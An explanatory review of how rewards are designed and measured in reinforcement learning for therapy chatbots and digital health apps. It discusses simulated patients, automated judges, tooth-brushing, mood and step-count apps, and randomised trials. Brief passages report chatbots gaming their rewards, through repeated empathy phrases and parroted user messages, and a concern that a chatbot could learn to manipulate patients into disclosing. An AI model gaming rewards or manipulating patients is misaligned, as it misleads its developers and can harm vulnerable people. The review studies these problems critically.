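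The trained version still had serious weaknesses. It recommended comprehensive and appropriate treatment in only 47% of interviews, and it missed at least one critical question in 61% of interviews with simulated patients. The researchers also wrote 256 scenarios to provoke unsafe behaviour. The trained version under-triaged the patient in 33 of them (12.9%), failing to direct someone in acute danger to urgent care. The untrained version under-triaged the patient in 30.5%. Many of the trained version's failures involved a crisis concealed behind physical complaints, such as a patient who mentioned access to a means of suicide in the middle of a routine medical story.

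The trained chatbot also held longer interviews with people, with a median of 60 turns with psychiatrists playing depressed patients, compared with 16 with simulated patients. The untrained version's median was 8 in both settings. Training had penalised interviews of 30 turns or more, but the human test had no limit. Real patients may tolerate 60 questions less well than the psychiatrists did.

Schmidgall and colleagues also raise a concern about rewarding a chatbot for getting guarded patients to talk. A good clinician earns their trust, but a chatbot trained with RL might learn manipulative shortcuts instead. The simulated patient's disclosures would not necessarily show which method the chatbot had used.

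### How much of the gain survives human judgement

The same study measured the gap between a rubric reward and what the reward is meant to measure, and did so more directly than most. The researchers compared three ways of scoring the 60 scenarios, replacing first the human scorer and then the human patient with a language model. The effect size in the table is the average gain from training divided by the standard deviation of the gains across scenarios.

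| Patient | Scorer | Effect size | Average gain on the automated scale | Correlation with psychiatrists on how much each scenario improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist | Psychiatrist | 0.71 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Psychiatrist | Language model | 1.48 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Language model | Language model | 2.11 | 0.34 | 0.09 |

On identical transcripts, the automated scores showed an effect about twice as large as the psychiatrists' scores did. This gap may at least partly reflect random variation in the psychiatrists' scores rather than a smaller average improvement, because only one psychiatrist scored each transcript and different people scored the two halves of a pair. If the gains they measured had the same average as the automated scorer's but were twice as spread out, their effect size would be half as large.

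The automated scorer's verdicts on individual scenarios are more worrying. It preferred the trained version in all 14 scenarios where the psychiatrists did not. It agreed with them in 41 of the 60 scenarios, but would have agreed in 46 if it had always chosen the trained version. Yet within each version, its scores correlated with theirs at almost 0.6, much like Claude's 0.56 in TherapyGym. A judge can thus be fairly good at ranking one chatbot's interviews with different patients and still be poor at identifying the cases where the chatbot it usually prefers is not the better one.

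With the same scorer, the average gain was 0.34 with simulated patients and 0.21 with human actors, more than a third less. The chat interface also changed, which may account for some of the difference. The simulation correctly showed that training helped on average but gave almost no information about which patients it helped most. A developer could use it to choose between two models but not to decide which patients a model is safe for.

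The measured gain also depended on which model judged the interviews. Across all 127 simulated interviews, the gain was 0.270 with a Gemini judge from the model family that supplied the training reward, and 0.165 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. Some of what the chatbot learned was probably specific to the judge used in training.

### Easy marks

Early in training, Doctor-R1 tended to repeat empathetic statements, even though empathy made up only about 8% of the weight in its reward. A sympathetic sentence can earn those marks in any reply, whereas a useful medical question depends on everything the patient has said. A model can therefore learn the easiest behaviour first even when that behaviour has a small weight in the reward.

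After training, the model's empathy score on a separate test rose from 43.2 to 93.8 out of 100, and its diagnostic accuracy also rose, from 49% to 60%. Five people without medical training compared its conversations with those of four other models and preferred it for empathy. However, *Doctor-R1* started from the same Qwen3-8B model that played its patients and computed its reward, so the doctor, patient and reward models may share weaknesses.

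A much weaker chatbot shows that a nearly perfect score can be misleading. In *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation*, Zhang and Ive (2025) trained GPT-2, a very small and old model, to suggest replies to therapists, using dialogue from the television series *In Treatment*, in which actors play therapists and patients. After each reply, the model labels the therapist's emotion, for example as "neutral" or "sadness". The reward combines text quality, relevance, empathy, positive sentiment and the match between this label and the one in the data.

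The trained model's emotion labels were 99.34% accurate, up from 67% for the original GPT-2. But the therapists in the data are mostly neutral, and Zhang and Ive acknowledge that the model overfitted to that label. A correct label is also weak evidence that the reply is good. When a user could not stop thinking about a grandmother who had died, the model asked what the user wanted to do for her, and labelled its question "neutral".

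The replies scored poorly on other measures. Their BLEU score, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference reply on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0111. That alone is weak evidence of failure, since two good replies to the same patient can have few words in common. But GPT-4o-mini also rated the replies only 1.7 out of 5 on average for qualities such as rapport and practical help, barely above the 1.66 for the version without RL.

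The relevance reward measured how similar the reply was in meaning to the user's own message, so repeating the message would earn the maximum. The model sometimes nearly did this. When a user said that an ex kept texting and that the user didn't know how to respond, the model asked whether the user was not sure how to respond. Therapists also reflect patients' words back to them, but they choose which words and when. Zhang and Ive suspect that they gave relevance too much weight, though a lower weight would still have rewarded repetition.

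### Does rated skill predict recovery?

None of these experiments measured whether patients got better, because the patients were simulated. Huang and colleagues say that their results do not establish any improvement in symptoms. The case for rewarding skill therefore depends on whether real patients recover better with therapists who score well on such scales.

Research on human therapists gives little support for the idea that patients of higher-rated therapists have better outcomes. Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010) reviewed 36 studies in *Therapist Adherence/Competence and Treatment Outcome*. The average correlation with patients' outcomes was 0.07 for rated competence and 0.02 for adherence (how closely therapists followed the treatment's methods). Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

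Unreliable ratings can explain only a little of why the correlation is so low. Random error in the ratings multiplies a correlation by the square root of their reliability. With a reliability of 0.59, that factor is about 0.77, so correcting for the error would raise the correlation only from 0.07 to 0.09.

A better explanation may be that the therapists in such studies are too alike. Most have training and supervision, so the studies mainly compare adequate therapists with good ones. TherapyGym's chatbot started near the bottom of the scale, setting no agenda and overlooking crises. Bringing it up to adequate practice could help patients a great deal, even if further gains in rated skill did not. In that case, a rubric would be more useful for making a poor chatbot adequate than for raising its score indefinitely.

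Therapists also adjust to their patients. They may apply techniques more thoroughly when a patient is stuck and relax when a patient is recovering. This would hide a real benefit of technique, because the patients doing worst would get the most thorough therapy. It also means that the right amount of technique varies from patient to patient, but a rubric reward gives higher marks for more technique with every simulated patient.

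The relationship between patient and therapist may be a better guide. Schmidgall and colleagues cite research linking better outcomes to a stronger working alliance, which means agreement on goals and tasks together with a personal bond. In their automated scoring of the simulated interviews, alliance and communication improved the most, from 0.32 to 0.83. The psychiatrists who scored the transcripts found a significant improvement in every clinical skill except fostering the relationship, or 17 of 18. The actors also completed a standard alliance questionnaire, but many of them marked it as not applicable to a single interview. In the 21 pairs with usable answers, the trained version averaged 2.45 and the untrained version 2.48.

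## Design studies: how rewards were set for health apps used by real people

The designers of an app that learns during a clinical trial usually get one attempt at setting the reward, whereas chatbot developers can train on thousands of simulated conversations and start again if the reward turns out badly. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, call their decisions a "one-way door" because changing the algorithm after a registered trial has begun can make the trial invalid. Designers therefore have to choose the reward beforehand, often with no data on how people respond to the app's messages.

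The reasoning behind the design of Oralytics, a tooth-brushing app, has been published in unusual detail. Brushing is easier to reward than mood because a sensor in the toothbrush measures it and depression cannot distort the reading. The designers still had to make several debatable choices.

### Scoring a session of brushing

Twice a day, Oralytics decides whether to send a prompt before the person's usual brushing time. The 2022 guidelines used the length of the next brushing session as the reward. In a companion paper, *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) replaced it with a measure of quality,

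Q = min(B − P, 180),

where B is the number of seconds the person brushes and P is the number of seconds they press too hard. Dentists recommend 120 seconds. The cap of 180 means that the algorithm gains nothing by encouraging people to brush for longer and longer.

The formula still fails to penalize excess pressure in some long sessions. It subtracts the seconds of excess pressure before capping the score at 180, so someone who brushes for 300 seconds and presses too hard for 100 of them scores the same as someone who brushes gently for 180. The designers also considered scoring how evenly people brushed the four areas of the mouth. They left this out because an algorithm that learns during a trial needs a reward that is reliably available, and in a pilot study the toothbrush recorded evenness in only about 82% of sessions, partly because people had to stand near the charging dock.

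### A cost for frequent prompts

The team assumed that a prompt could improve the next brushing session or leave it unchanged, but never make it worse. With Q as its reward, a bandit would therefore have no reason to hold back a prompt that helped even slightly. But people who receive too many prompts may get annoyed or stop noticing them (habituation), and then the useful ones fail too. The reward is therefore R = Q − C. The cost C is zero if the app sends nothing. If it sends a prompt,

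C = ξ₁ × [B̄ > 111 and Ā > 0.5] + ξ₂ × [Ā > 0.8].

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 if not. B̄ is the person's average brushing quality over the past 14 occasions, and Ā is the share of those occasions on which the app sent a prompt. Both averages give more weight to recent occasions, with about 11% on the latest and about 4% on the oldest. The weight ξ₁ applies to people who already brush well, whom the team expected to lose patience sooner, and ξ₂ applies to everyone. The figure of 111 seconds is the median brushing time in an earlier study of 32 people. Experts chose the 50% and 80% thresholds.

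The team planned to set both weights to 100. At that setting, prompting a good brusher who has received prompts on 60% of recent occasions carries a penalty of 100 seconds, while prompting a poor brusher with the same history carries none. At 90%, the penalties are 200 seconds for the good brusher and 100 for the poor one. A good brusher, who averages more than 111 seconds, can improve by less than 69 before reaching the cap, so on average no prompt could add enough brushing time to offset a penalty of 100. The penalty therefore amounts to a rule against prompting good brushers more than about half the time.

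A bandit needs this cost because it ignores later effects. Let V(s) be the total brushing quality the app can still obtain when a person is in state s. Full RL would send a prompt only if its immediate benefit were greater than

E[V(next state) | no prompt] − E[V(next state) | prompt],

which is the future brushing that the prompt sacrifices by making the person less responsive. A bandit treats this difference as zero, and C is a rough estimate of it. The team decided against full RL because it would have to learn many more parameters from limited, noisy data.

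The same method could make the anxiety app's bandit recommend exposure. In the earlier example with γ at 0.9, the later benefit of an exposure exercise was worth 2.7 points, so a bonus of 2.7 would make exposure the better choice. But the designers would need to know the size of that benefit in advance. The penalty in Oralytics also allows only for harmful delayed effects. If prompts help people form a lasting habit, the penalty will discourage some prompts that are worth sending.

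Trella and colleagues train the algorithm on R but judge it by Q, which they regard as the real goal. The reward deliberately differs from the goal, and training on R should produce better brushing than training on Q directly.

HeartSteps, the walking app, also adjusts for habituation based on how many messages it has recently sent. Its adjustment depends only on past messages, whereas the penalty in Oralytics also depends on how well the person has been brushing. HeartSteps therefore makes the same adjustment for someone who walks a lot as for someone who walks very little, if both have recently received the same number of messages.

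Both apps measure burden by the number of messages, which may miss what matters most in a therapy app. A suggestion to ring a friend could be welcome on most evenings but painful just after an argument with that friend, and it would count the same in both cases.

### Testing the weights on simulated brushers

To choose ξ₁ and ξ₂, the team built simulated users from the brushing records of 13 people. These people had skipped 48% of their sessions, so each simulated user had one model for whether they brushed and another for how well. The records came from a study without prompts, so the team had to invent the effect of a prompt on each person.

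They also had to make up a rule for how users habituate to prompts. If a simulated user received too many prompts, the effect of later prompts shrank to 80%, 50% or 0% of its original size, depending on the version of the simulation. A week later, the effect returned to full size if the prompts had become less frequent. Otherwise it shrank again. The team simulated trials of 72 users and repeated each one 100 times for every combination of weights.

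Following their own guidelines, they compared the weights by the average brushing quality across all users and by the 25th percentile, the level that a quarter of users fall below. They used the 25th percentile to check that a good average did not hide poor results for the people who brushed worst.

Using no cost gave the worst result on both measures in every version, but the best weights varied. When habituation was severe, a higher ξ₂ worked better for both the average user and the 25th percentile. The best ξ₁ for the 25th percentile was zero, because people who brush badly rarely meet the condition for that cost. The team set both weights to 100 as a compromise and planned to revisit them as more data came in.

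The finding that a cost term helps is partly built into the simulation, because simulated users tire of prompts at the same thresholds the cost formula uses (111 seconds, 50% and 80%). If real people tire after three prompts in a row, or never tire, these tests cannot show how well the cost term would work. The simulation also assumes that prompts never make brushing worse. Its results are therefore better evidence for how to set the weights if the team's theory of habituation is right than for the theory itself.

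The check on the 25th percentile has limits too. With only 13 people, the result for the worst-off quarter depends heavily on the habits of three or four real individuals. The check also identifies people who do badly, who may not be the people the app harms. If prompts made a good brusher somewhat worse, that person could still be well above the 25th percentile. In a mood app, someone's average rating might similarly fall from 7 to 5 while others remain at 3. To find such people, designers would have to compare each person's result with an estimate of how they would have done without the app. A check at the 25th percentile also wouldn't reliably detect harm to the 2% of users who were susceptible in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

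### Fixing the algorithm in advance

The team tried a pilot version of the algorithm on 10 people in spring 2023 and finalised it for the main trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024. The trial enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles for 70 days each. The algorithm updated its estimates every Sunday, but the reward formula and the method of learning stayed the same.

Fixing these in advance lets other researchers see exactly what the trial tested and prevents a team from adjusting the reward until the results look good. However, it conflicts with one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies for an incomplete reward, which is to keep revising it. The Oralytics team instead revises the algorithm between trials. That is reasonable if the worst that can happen in 70 days is some annoying notifications, but less so if the app could deepen someone's depression in that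 time.

Even a fixed algorithm can make a trial's results hard to replicate. In *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions*, Zhang, Closser and colleagues (2024) give an example with two rounds, in each of which people may or may not be sent a prompt. Prompts make no difference in the first round and lower the outcome by 0.25 in the second, as might happen when people become fed up. A common type of bandit algorithm uses whichever option did better in the first round for almost everyone in the second. Since the options were equally good in the first round, chance decides which one that is. If the algorithm uses that option 95% of the time, the average outcome over both rounds will be about −0.12 in half of all trials and −0.01 in the other half, however many people take part.

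Ordinary Thompson sampling has a similar problem, so Oralytics used a modified version in which the probability of a prompt changes smoothly with the evidence and stays within set limits. The limits also ensured that the app sometimes prompted and sometimes didn't in every situation, which the researchers needed in order to estimate the effect of prompts afterwards. As a result, the app will sometimes prompt a person when the algorithm predicts that a prompt will be useless. This hardly matters for brushing, but an app for people at risk of suicide would need to rule out some messages entirely in some situations.

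### What the team monitored and found

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) reports that staff checked every day whether anyone was receiving too many or too few prompts. Each morning, the system also prepared a 70-day schedule for the phone to follow if the algorithm failed. The algorithm failed twice, affecting 23 people the first time and 24 the second. On another occasion, a different part of the software stopped waiting too soon and sent some participants blank schedules.

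In *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) describe these problems alongside those of MiWaves, the cannabis app. On the first day of the MiWaves trial, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the algorithm's list still included them, so the algorithm assigned some people treatments meant for others. The developers fixed the error within a day. No excessive prompting was detected in either trial.

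These checks can show that the software works as its designers intended, but not that they chose the right goal. The MiWaves algorithm, for example, is designed to increase engagement with the app and its suggestions. If cannabis use rose along with engagement, the checks on the algorithm would not detect a problem.

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* reports that the Oralytics algorithm learned to favour evening prompts for people who had been brushing badly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It also learned to avoid morning prompts for people who were brushing almost ideally, had received several prompts and had opened the app. Simulations suggest that these two patterns are unlikely to be due to chance. The paper leaves for later the main analysis of whether prompts improved brushing.

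The trial provides less evidence on whether the penalty for frequent prompts was well chosen. At least three quarters of the time, people had received prompts on about 45% or fewer of recent occasions, which is below both thresholds. The penalty may have kept prompts infrequent, or the algorithm may have often estimated that a prompt would have too little benefit to send even without the penalty.

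A more basic problem emerged in a later analysis. Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, examined 1,808 mornings and evenings on which a participant both received a prompt and brushed. In 47.6% of them, the person had brushed before the prompt arrived. Participants had stated their usual brushing times before the trial, and the app never updated them. (Earlier papers say that prompts went out an hour before the stated times, but this analysis says they went out at those times.)

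Late prompts also make prompting appear less effective than it is. Suppose a prompt adds 20 seconds of brushing if it arrives in time. If about half of the prompts arrive too late, the average benefit will appear to be only about 10 seconds, and the algorithm may stop sending prompts that would have worked at a better time. Changing the reward's weights would not help, because the reward already measures each session correctly. Similarly, a breathing exercise in a therapy app could appear useless for someone only because it has been arriving after their panic attacks.

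In the follow-up trial, which was still running in 2026, the app now decides whether to send a prompt by the equivalent of a coin toss, which limits prompts to an average of one a day. It learns only *when* to send them, by predicting each person's next brushing time and scheduling the prompt earlier if the prediction is uncertain. The first 20 people to finish brushed within three hours after the scheduled time in 59% of sessions, compared with 49% for the times they had stated themselves. But for one person in the earlier data, the adaptive schedule did worse than the stated times, because their routine was so irregular that the app had little to learn from except noise.

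Zhang and colleagues had expected the follow-up trial to use a revised bandit. Instead, a coin toss decides who gets a prompt, so the reward no longer affects that decision. Predicting when someone will brush is safer for a learning system than deciding what will make them brush, because a wrong prediction soon becomes obvious.

### Rewarding variety as well as completion

The Grow It! app offers young people a daily challenge based on cognitive behavioural therapy. In each challenge, users practise one of four ways of coping: acceptance, distraction, problem-solving or seeking social support. In *Responsible data selection method for algorithmic personalization of health apps*, De Groot, Gadiraju and colleagues (2026) used records from 1,181 Grow It! users aged 12 to 25 to design an RL algorithm that would choose the type of challenge. They tested it in simulation but have not put it into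 the app.

Rewarding completion alone might lead the algorithm to keep offering each person their favourite type of challenge. A socially anxious teenager could then complete dozens of distraction challenges and never ask a friend for help. Letting users choose their own challenges could have the same result. The researchers therefore give the algorithm a reward of 1 − C/5 for each completed challenge, where C is the number of challenges of that type the person has already completed, capped at 4. An uncompleted challenge earns no reward. The first completed challenge of a type earns 1, the second 0.8, and the fifth and later ones 0.2.

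Suppose this teenager has completed four distraction challenges and has a 70% chance of completing another. The expected immediate reward for offering another is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. A first social-support challenge has a higher expected reward, 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, even with only a 30% chance of completion, which favors offering it. This reward discourages repeating the same type of challenge, whereas the cost term in Oralytics discourages too many interventions of any kind.

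In the simulations, choosing challenges at random gave a completion rate of 52.8%. An algorithm that used only the counts of past challenges increased variety but lowered completion to 50.1%. Adding the person's mood and whether they had completed a challenge the day before raised completion to 57.9% and also improved variety. Tiredness worked about as well as mood, so the app could avoid asking teenagers about their emotions, which are more sensitive.

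These gains may not carry over to the app's actual users, who completed only 29.5% of their daily challenges. The analysis needed answers to the app's questionnaires around each challenge, so it probably over-represents the most engaged users. Everyone also received the types of challenge in the same order, so it is hard to separate a type's appeal from the effect of the day it was given. The researchers report only averages, and no check on the worst-off users like the one in Oralytics.

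The reward relies on two assumptions, that practising more types of coping is better for everyone and that completing a challenge means learning from it. The researchers cite evidence linking flexible coping to resilience, which partly supports the first assumption, but a person might do best with two methods they trust. The target of four completed challenges of each type was also convenient rather than a clinical threshold.

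### Aiming for a level of fear

Exposure therapy requires another kind of reward, because a patient may learn nothing without some fear but may leave if the fear is too strong. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues use RL in virtual-reality exposure for people afraid of spiders. Their system is designed to bring the patient's measured stress to a target level rather than minimize it.

A simple reward of this type is −|x − x\*|, where x is the measured stress and x\* is the target. If the target is 6 on a scale of 0 to 10, a small, still spider that produces a stress level of 2 gives a reward of −4, a larger one that produces 6 gives 0, and one that runs towards the patient and produces 9 gives −3. Using a target lets even a bandit algorithm recommend exposure, whereas an algorithm rewarded for low stress would choose the small spider or none at all.

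The target has to be right, however, and it may need to change from one session to the next. The reward also penalizes too much stress and too little equally, although a terrified patient may never return. Designers could make the penalty steeper above the target. As the patient gets used to spiders, stress falls below the target, so the algorithm will look for more frightening ones. Up to a point, that is how exposure therapy is supposed to progress. But someone who has recovered could never reach the target stress level, so the designers also need a rule for when to stop.

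The stress reading can also be wrong. If a patient moves around or sweats because of the headset, this could register as fear, and the algorithm would then show easier spiders than the patient needs. A patient who has learned to look away might have a low reading without having learned that the spider is harmless.

The cap in Oralytics also sets a level that counts as enough, but without a penalty for exceeding it. A mood app could use a similar cap, so that a rating of 7 out of 9 earned as much reward as a 9. This would remove the incentive to pursue constant happiness, but the app could still earn more reward by reassuring an anxious person whose rating was 4.

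## Randomised trials: did optimising the signal improve patients' health?

A reward can seem sensible and do well in simulation without making anyone healthier. The StayWell trial tested whether optimising a mood rating improved mental health by also measuring depression and anxiety with questionnaires that were not used in the reward.

### StayWell's three arms

Arévalo Avalos and colleagues enrolled adults across the United States from December 2021, mostly through social media adverts. The analysis covers 1,121 people. Their average age was 38, and 78% were women.

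In the adaptive arm, the algorithm chose each day's tip from a bank of 192 tips on subjects such as tolerating distress and getting on with other people. In the random arm, the type and timing of tips were random. The control arm got no tips. Everyone received the daily mood question, sometimes a reminder, and often a short comment on their rating.

The algorithm modelled each person with a linear regression, which predicts the next mood rating as a weighted sum of variables such as the day of the week, the past week's average mood and the number of days since the last tip of each type.

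After 60 days, 949 people completed the exit survey. The PHQ-8 runs from 0 to 24 and the GAD-7 from 0 to 21.

| Arm | Depression (PHQ-8), start and end | Change | Anxiety (GAD-7), start and end | Change | Mood questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 11.52, 8.38 | −3.14 | 10.56, 7.62 | −2.94 | 74% |
| Random | 10.89, 8.39 | −2.50 | 9.81, 7.71 | −2.10 | 76% |
| Control | 10.91, 8.25 | −2.66 | 9.95, 7.77 | −2.18 | 81% |

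Symptoms fell by about a quarter overall, and the differences between the arms were not statistically significant (p = 0.23 for depression and 0.053 for anxiety). The anxiety difference was close to significance, but the adaptive arm started with higher scores and finished level with the others. People who start with more symptoms usually improve more. In this trial, those with a PHQ-8 score of 10 or above improved by 4.45 points on average, and those below 10 by only 0.47. Some of the adaptive arm's larger fall would probably have happened whichever tips people received.

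The trial was large enough to find a moderate benefit. *A Text Messaging Intervention for Coping With Social Distancing During COVID-19* (Figueroa, Hernandez-Ramos and colleagues, 2021), the protocol for an earlier version, called for 128 people to detect a difference of half a standard deviation between two arms. In the later trial, 635 people in the adaptive and random arms completed the exit survey. The published figures give a difference in depression of 0.64 points between these arms (95% confidence interval about −0.1 to 1.4). The algorithm may therefore have helped a little, but a benefit of two points is very unlikely.

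The adaptive arm answered the fewest mood questions, although the researchers had expected it to answer the most. Its reply rate was significantly lower than the control arm's but not significantly different from the random arm's. The tips themselves may have put some people off. People who received a comment on every rating also replied slightly less often than those who received one a third of the time (76% versus 80%). Unlike the reward in Oralytics, StayWell's had no penalty for burden, so if the algorithm had annoyed people into not replying, it would have lost data without any reduction in its reward.

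### Why choosing the tips made no difference

One explanation is that rating one's mood is itself a treatment, which could leave little for the tips to add. Tracking moods is a standard part of CBT, and a daily question may prompt people to notice how they feel and do something about it. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues point to their earlier study, in which mood ratings rose for the first two or three weeks regardless of which message people received, or whether they received one at all.

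The trial cannot confirm this because every arm received the question. People also tend to sign up for help when they feel worse than usual, and many would have improved anyway. That would produce the same pattern of large improvements among people who started with severe symptoms and almost none among the rest. Distinguishing the two explanations would require an arm that received nothing between the two surveys.

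Another explanation is that the algorithm had too little data to learn from. It had 19 options: six types of tip at three times of day, plus sending nothing. A person who answered 74% of the questions over the 60-day programme had supplied only about 44 ratings by the end, or an average of 2.3 per option. With so few ratings, an algorithm will mostly fit noise.

The situation may have been slightly better than that. The earlier version used one regression for the type of message and another for its timing. If the new algorithm did the same, it had about six ratings for each of the seven options (six types of tip or none). But the earlier version chose between only two types of message, so the new design made the learning problem much harder without lengthening the programme.

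Missing replies made this worse. Half of all participants answered at least 90% of the questions, but the average was 77%, so some people must have answered very few, leaving their models with almost no data. If people also skipped the question on bad days, the algorithm would have learned from biased ratings, though the published analysis does not test for this.

The counts of tips suggest that the algorithm barely personalised them. If it had learned that someone did best with tips on distress, it should have sent that person a lot of them. But the most tips of any one type that anyone received was 18 in both arms, which is about what chance would produce among so many people. The averages were almost identical, at roughly eight of each type per person in both arms. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues describe the adaptive arm's selection as more varied, but the ranges they report hardly differ.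 These counts don't show whether the algorithm chose better days or times for each type.

StayWell did not include average mood among its outcomes, so it is unclear whether mood ratings rose any faster in the adaptive arm. If the algorithm had raised ratings without improving symptoms, that would be evidence that mood was a misspecified reward. But the similar mix of tips makes it more likely that the optimisation failed before the quality of the reward could matter. For the same reason, the trial is little evidence that a stronger algorithm could optimise mood ratings safely.

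### Milder cases and a coding error

After finding no overall difference, the researchers split the participants by severity. Among the 403 people with a PHQ-8 score below 10, depression fell by 1.18 points more in the adaptive arm than in the random arm (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 2.26). The researchers write in their discussion that the adaptive arm also did better than the control arm in this group, but they report a significant difference only with the random arm.

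This result is a reason for another trial rather than evidence of a benefit. It was one of four subgroup comparisons that the team chose after seeing the main results. If the algorithm made no difference to anyone, four independent tests would still produce at least one significant result 19% of the time. The gap of 1.18 points is also odd, because the whole group improved by less than half a point. This implies that people who received random tips hardly improved at all, which may partly explain why the algorithm looked good.

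A coding error also prevented 97 people in the adaptive arm from receiving the messages the algorithm was supposed to send, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. Excluding people after randomisation can create differences between arms that randomisation was meant to prevent, although this is less of a concern if the error affected people at random.

Something else seems to have happened as well, because with those 97 people the adaptive arm would have had 475 members, compared with 377 and 366 in the other arms, although the randomisation was supposed to keep the three equal. All 378 people left in the adaptive arm have an answer on record about past use of mental health services, but only 142 in the random arm and 196 in the control arm do. Perhaps the team added that question partway through and enrolled replacements for the adaptive arm later. If so, its members joined at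 a different time from many of the people they were compared with. In the adaptive arm, 32% also reported that they found it very hard to pay for basic needs, against 23% in the random arm.

### Chronic pain: deciding how much therapy to give

The trial with the strongest health outcome used RL for a different kind of decision, how much therapist time to give each patient. *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Krein and colleagues, 2016) describes a plan to treat veterans with chronic back pain by telephone. Therapists are scarce, and some patients improve after a session or two while others need many more. Each week, the algorithm would recommend a full session with a therapist, a 15-minute call or a recorded message from the therapist. It would learn from all patients together, so that later patients benefited from what it had learned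 from earlier ones.

The team planned to use the patient's pedometer step count as the reward, which they chose as an objective measure of physical function. Step count alone would fully reward a patient who walked a long way in severe pain. The completed trial used a score that combined steps with how much pain interfered with the patient's life, according to Healio's *For chronic pain, AI-assisted therapy may be just as good* (2022). Patients reported both in short daily automated calls, and the system had the data it needed for 94% of its decisions.

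The trial randomised 278 patients to this programme or to ten weekly 45-minute calls with a therapist. The main outcome was disability, measured by a questionnaire scored from 0 to 24. According to the abstract, reprinted by Neuroscience News, disability at three months was 0.72 points lower with the algorithm (95% confidence interval from 2.06 lower to 0.62 higher), which met the trial's standard for being no worse than ordinary therapy. At six months, the difference was 1.24 points, and 37% of patients in the algorithm group had improved by a clinically meaningful amount, compared with 19% of those given weekly calls. Healio quotes the researchers as saying that the programme used only 30% of the therapist time.

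These are good results for the programme as a whole, but they are weaker evidence about RL. No comparison arm had shorter sessions assigned by a fixed rule or at random. The patients in the algorithm's arm also reported their symptoms every day, and 82% of them completed all ten weeks, compared with 57% in ordinary therapy. Convenience and daily monitoring could explain the outcome even if the algorithm chose sessions no better than chance.

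The trial's design shows how to limit what a learning system can do wrong. Every option was a form of the same established therapy, so the worst mistake the algorithm could make was to give someone too little of a therapist's time. A panel of experts could add rules to prevent that. The protocol's example was to recommend two full sessions if a patient's activity fell by more than 20% two weeks in a row. The researchers also excluded people who were suicidal, severely depressed or psychotic, so the trial cannot show whether the approach is safe for them.

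### Steps and pills

The other trials rewarded behaviour that a device could record. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) reports DIAMANTE, a trial that aimed to get people with diabetes and symptoms of depression to walk more. The reward was the person's step count over the coming day, which the app read from their phone. The algorithm chose a message about the person's step count, a motivational message and the time of day to send them. The other arms received messages at random or only a weekly question about mood.

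Over 24 weeks, the estimated daily step count rose by 606 in the adaptive arm, 59 in the random arm and 136 in the control arm, and the differences were highly significant. But as in StayWell, the adaptive arm started lower, averaging 2,277 steps on the first day, compared with about 3,500 and 3,700 in the other arms. The researchers' statistical model estimates a smaller gap at the start and similar step counts at the end, about 3,800 in the adaptive arm, 3,760 in the random arm and 3,620 in the control arm. Some of the apparent gain could be people returning to their usual level after a low start.

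The published interval around the estimate of 3.6 extra steps a day (2.45 to 4.78) is also too narrow. The model allows people to differ in how much they walk but assumes that everyone in an arm has the same trend, and people's trends do differ. The analysis included 168 people rather than the planned 276.

Any true gain may have come from the adaptive arm receiving more messages rather than from personalisation. The adaptive arm received no motivational message on 9% of occasions, compared with 24% in the random arm, where messages were chosen at random and sending none was one of the options. The reward could also rise without any extra walking, because phones count steps only when people carry them and the researchers gave no instructions about carrying them. A message such as "you walked 3,824 steps yesterday" might persuade someone to take their phone to the kitchen, which would add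 steps they would have taken anyway.

REINFORCE used a reward that is harder to inflate by accident. Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, gave 60 people with type 2 diabetes electronic pill bottles that recorded each opening. The reward was the share of the day's doses taken, from 0 to 1. A bandit algorithm chose which features to include in a daily text, such as a mention of loved ones or a count of the days the patient had taken their pills. The control group had the same bottles but received no motivational texts.

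Over six months, patients who received the texts took 74.3% of their doses, compared with 67.7% for those who did not. Adjusting for differences between the groups at the start doubled the gap to 13.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.7 to 27.1. The result depends heavily on this adjustment, since the unadjusted interval would run from roughly −9 to 22. Patients also varied much more than the team had expected, so reaching the planned precision would have required nearly six times as many people. The team deliberately left out a group with ordinary, unpersonalised texts, so the trial cannot separate the effect of RL from the effect of being texted every day.

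Some of REINFORCE's texts described the harm skipping medication could do. The algorithm sent these often at first and less often later. If they had worked best, it would have kept sending them however much they frightened people, because the reward counted only doses taken.

In PEARL, by far the largest of these trials, Lee and colleagues randomised 13,463 Fitbit users to one of four arms for 60 days. One arm received no nudges, one received them at random, and one received nudges that matched the barriers to exercise people had named in a survey. In the fourth, a bandit chose each nudge's theme from six options and its time of day from two. Its reward was the change in steps over the next 24 hours as a fraction of the person's usual count. The reward therefore gave more weight to extra steps by less active people. An extra 500 steps earned 0.2 for someone who normally walked 2,500 and 0.07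 for someone who normally walked 7,500.

In the first month, participants in the RL arm walked 218 more steps a day than those in the random arm, relative to baseline. In the second month, the difference fell to 147 steps and was no longer significant. None of the four primary comparisons was significant that month. Participants in the RL arm did walk 210 more steps a day than those in the arm without nudges (p = 0.01), about 4% of a typical participant's daily count, but this was not a primary comparison.

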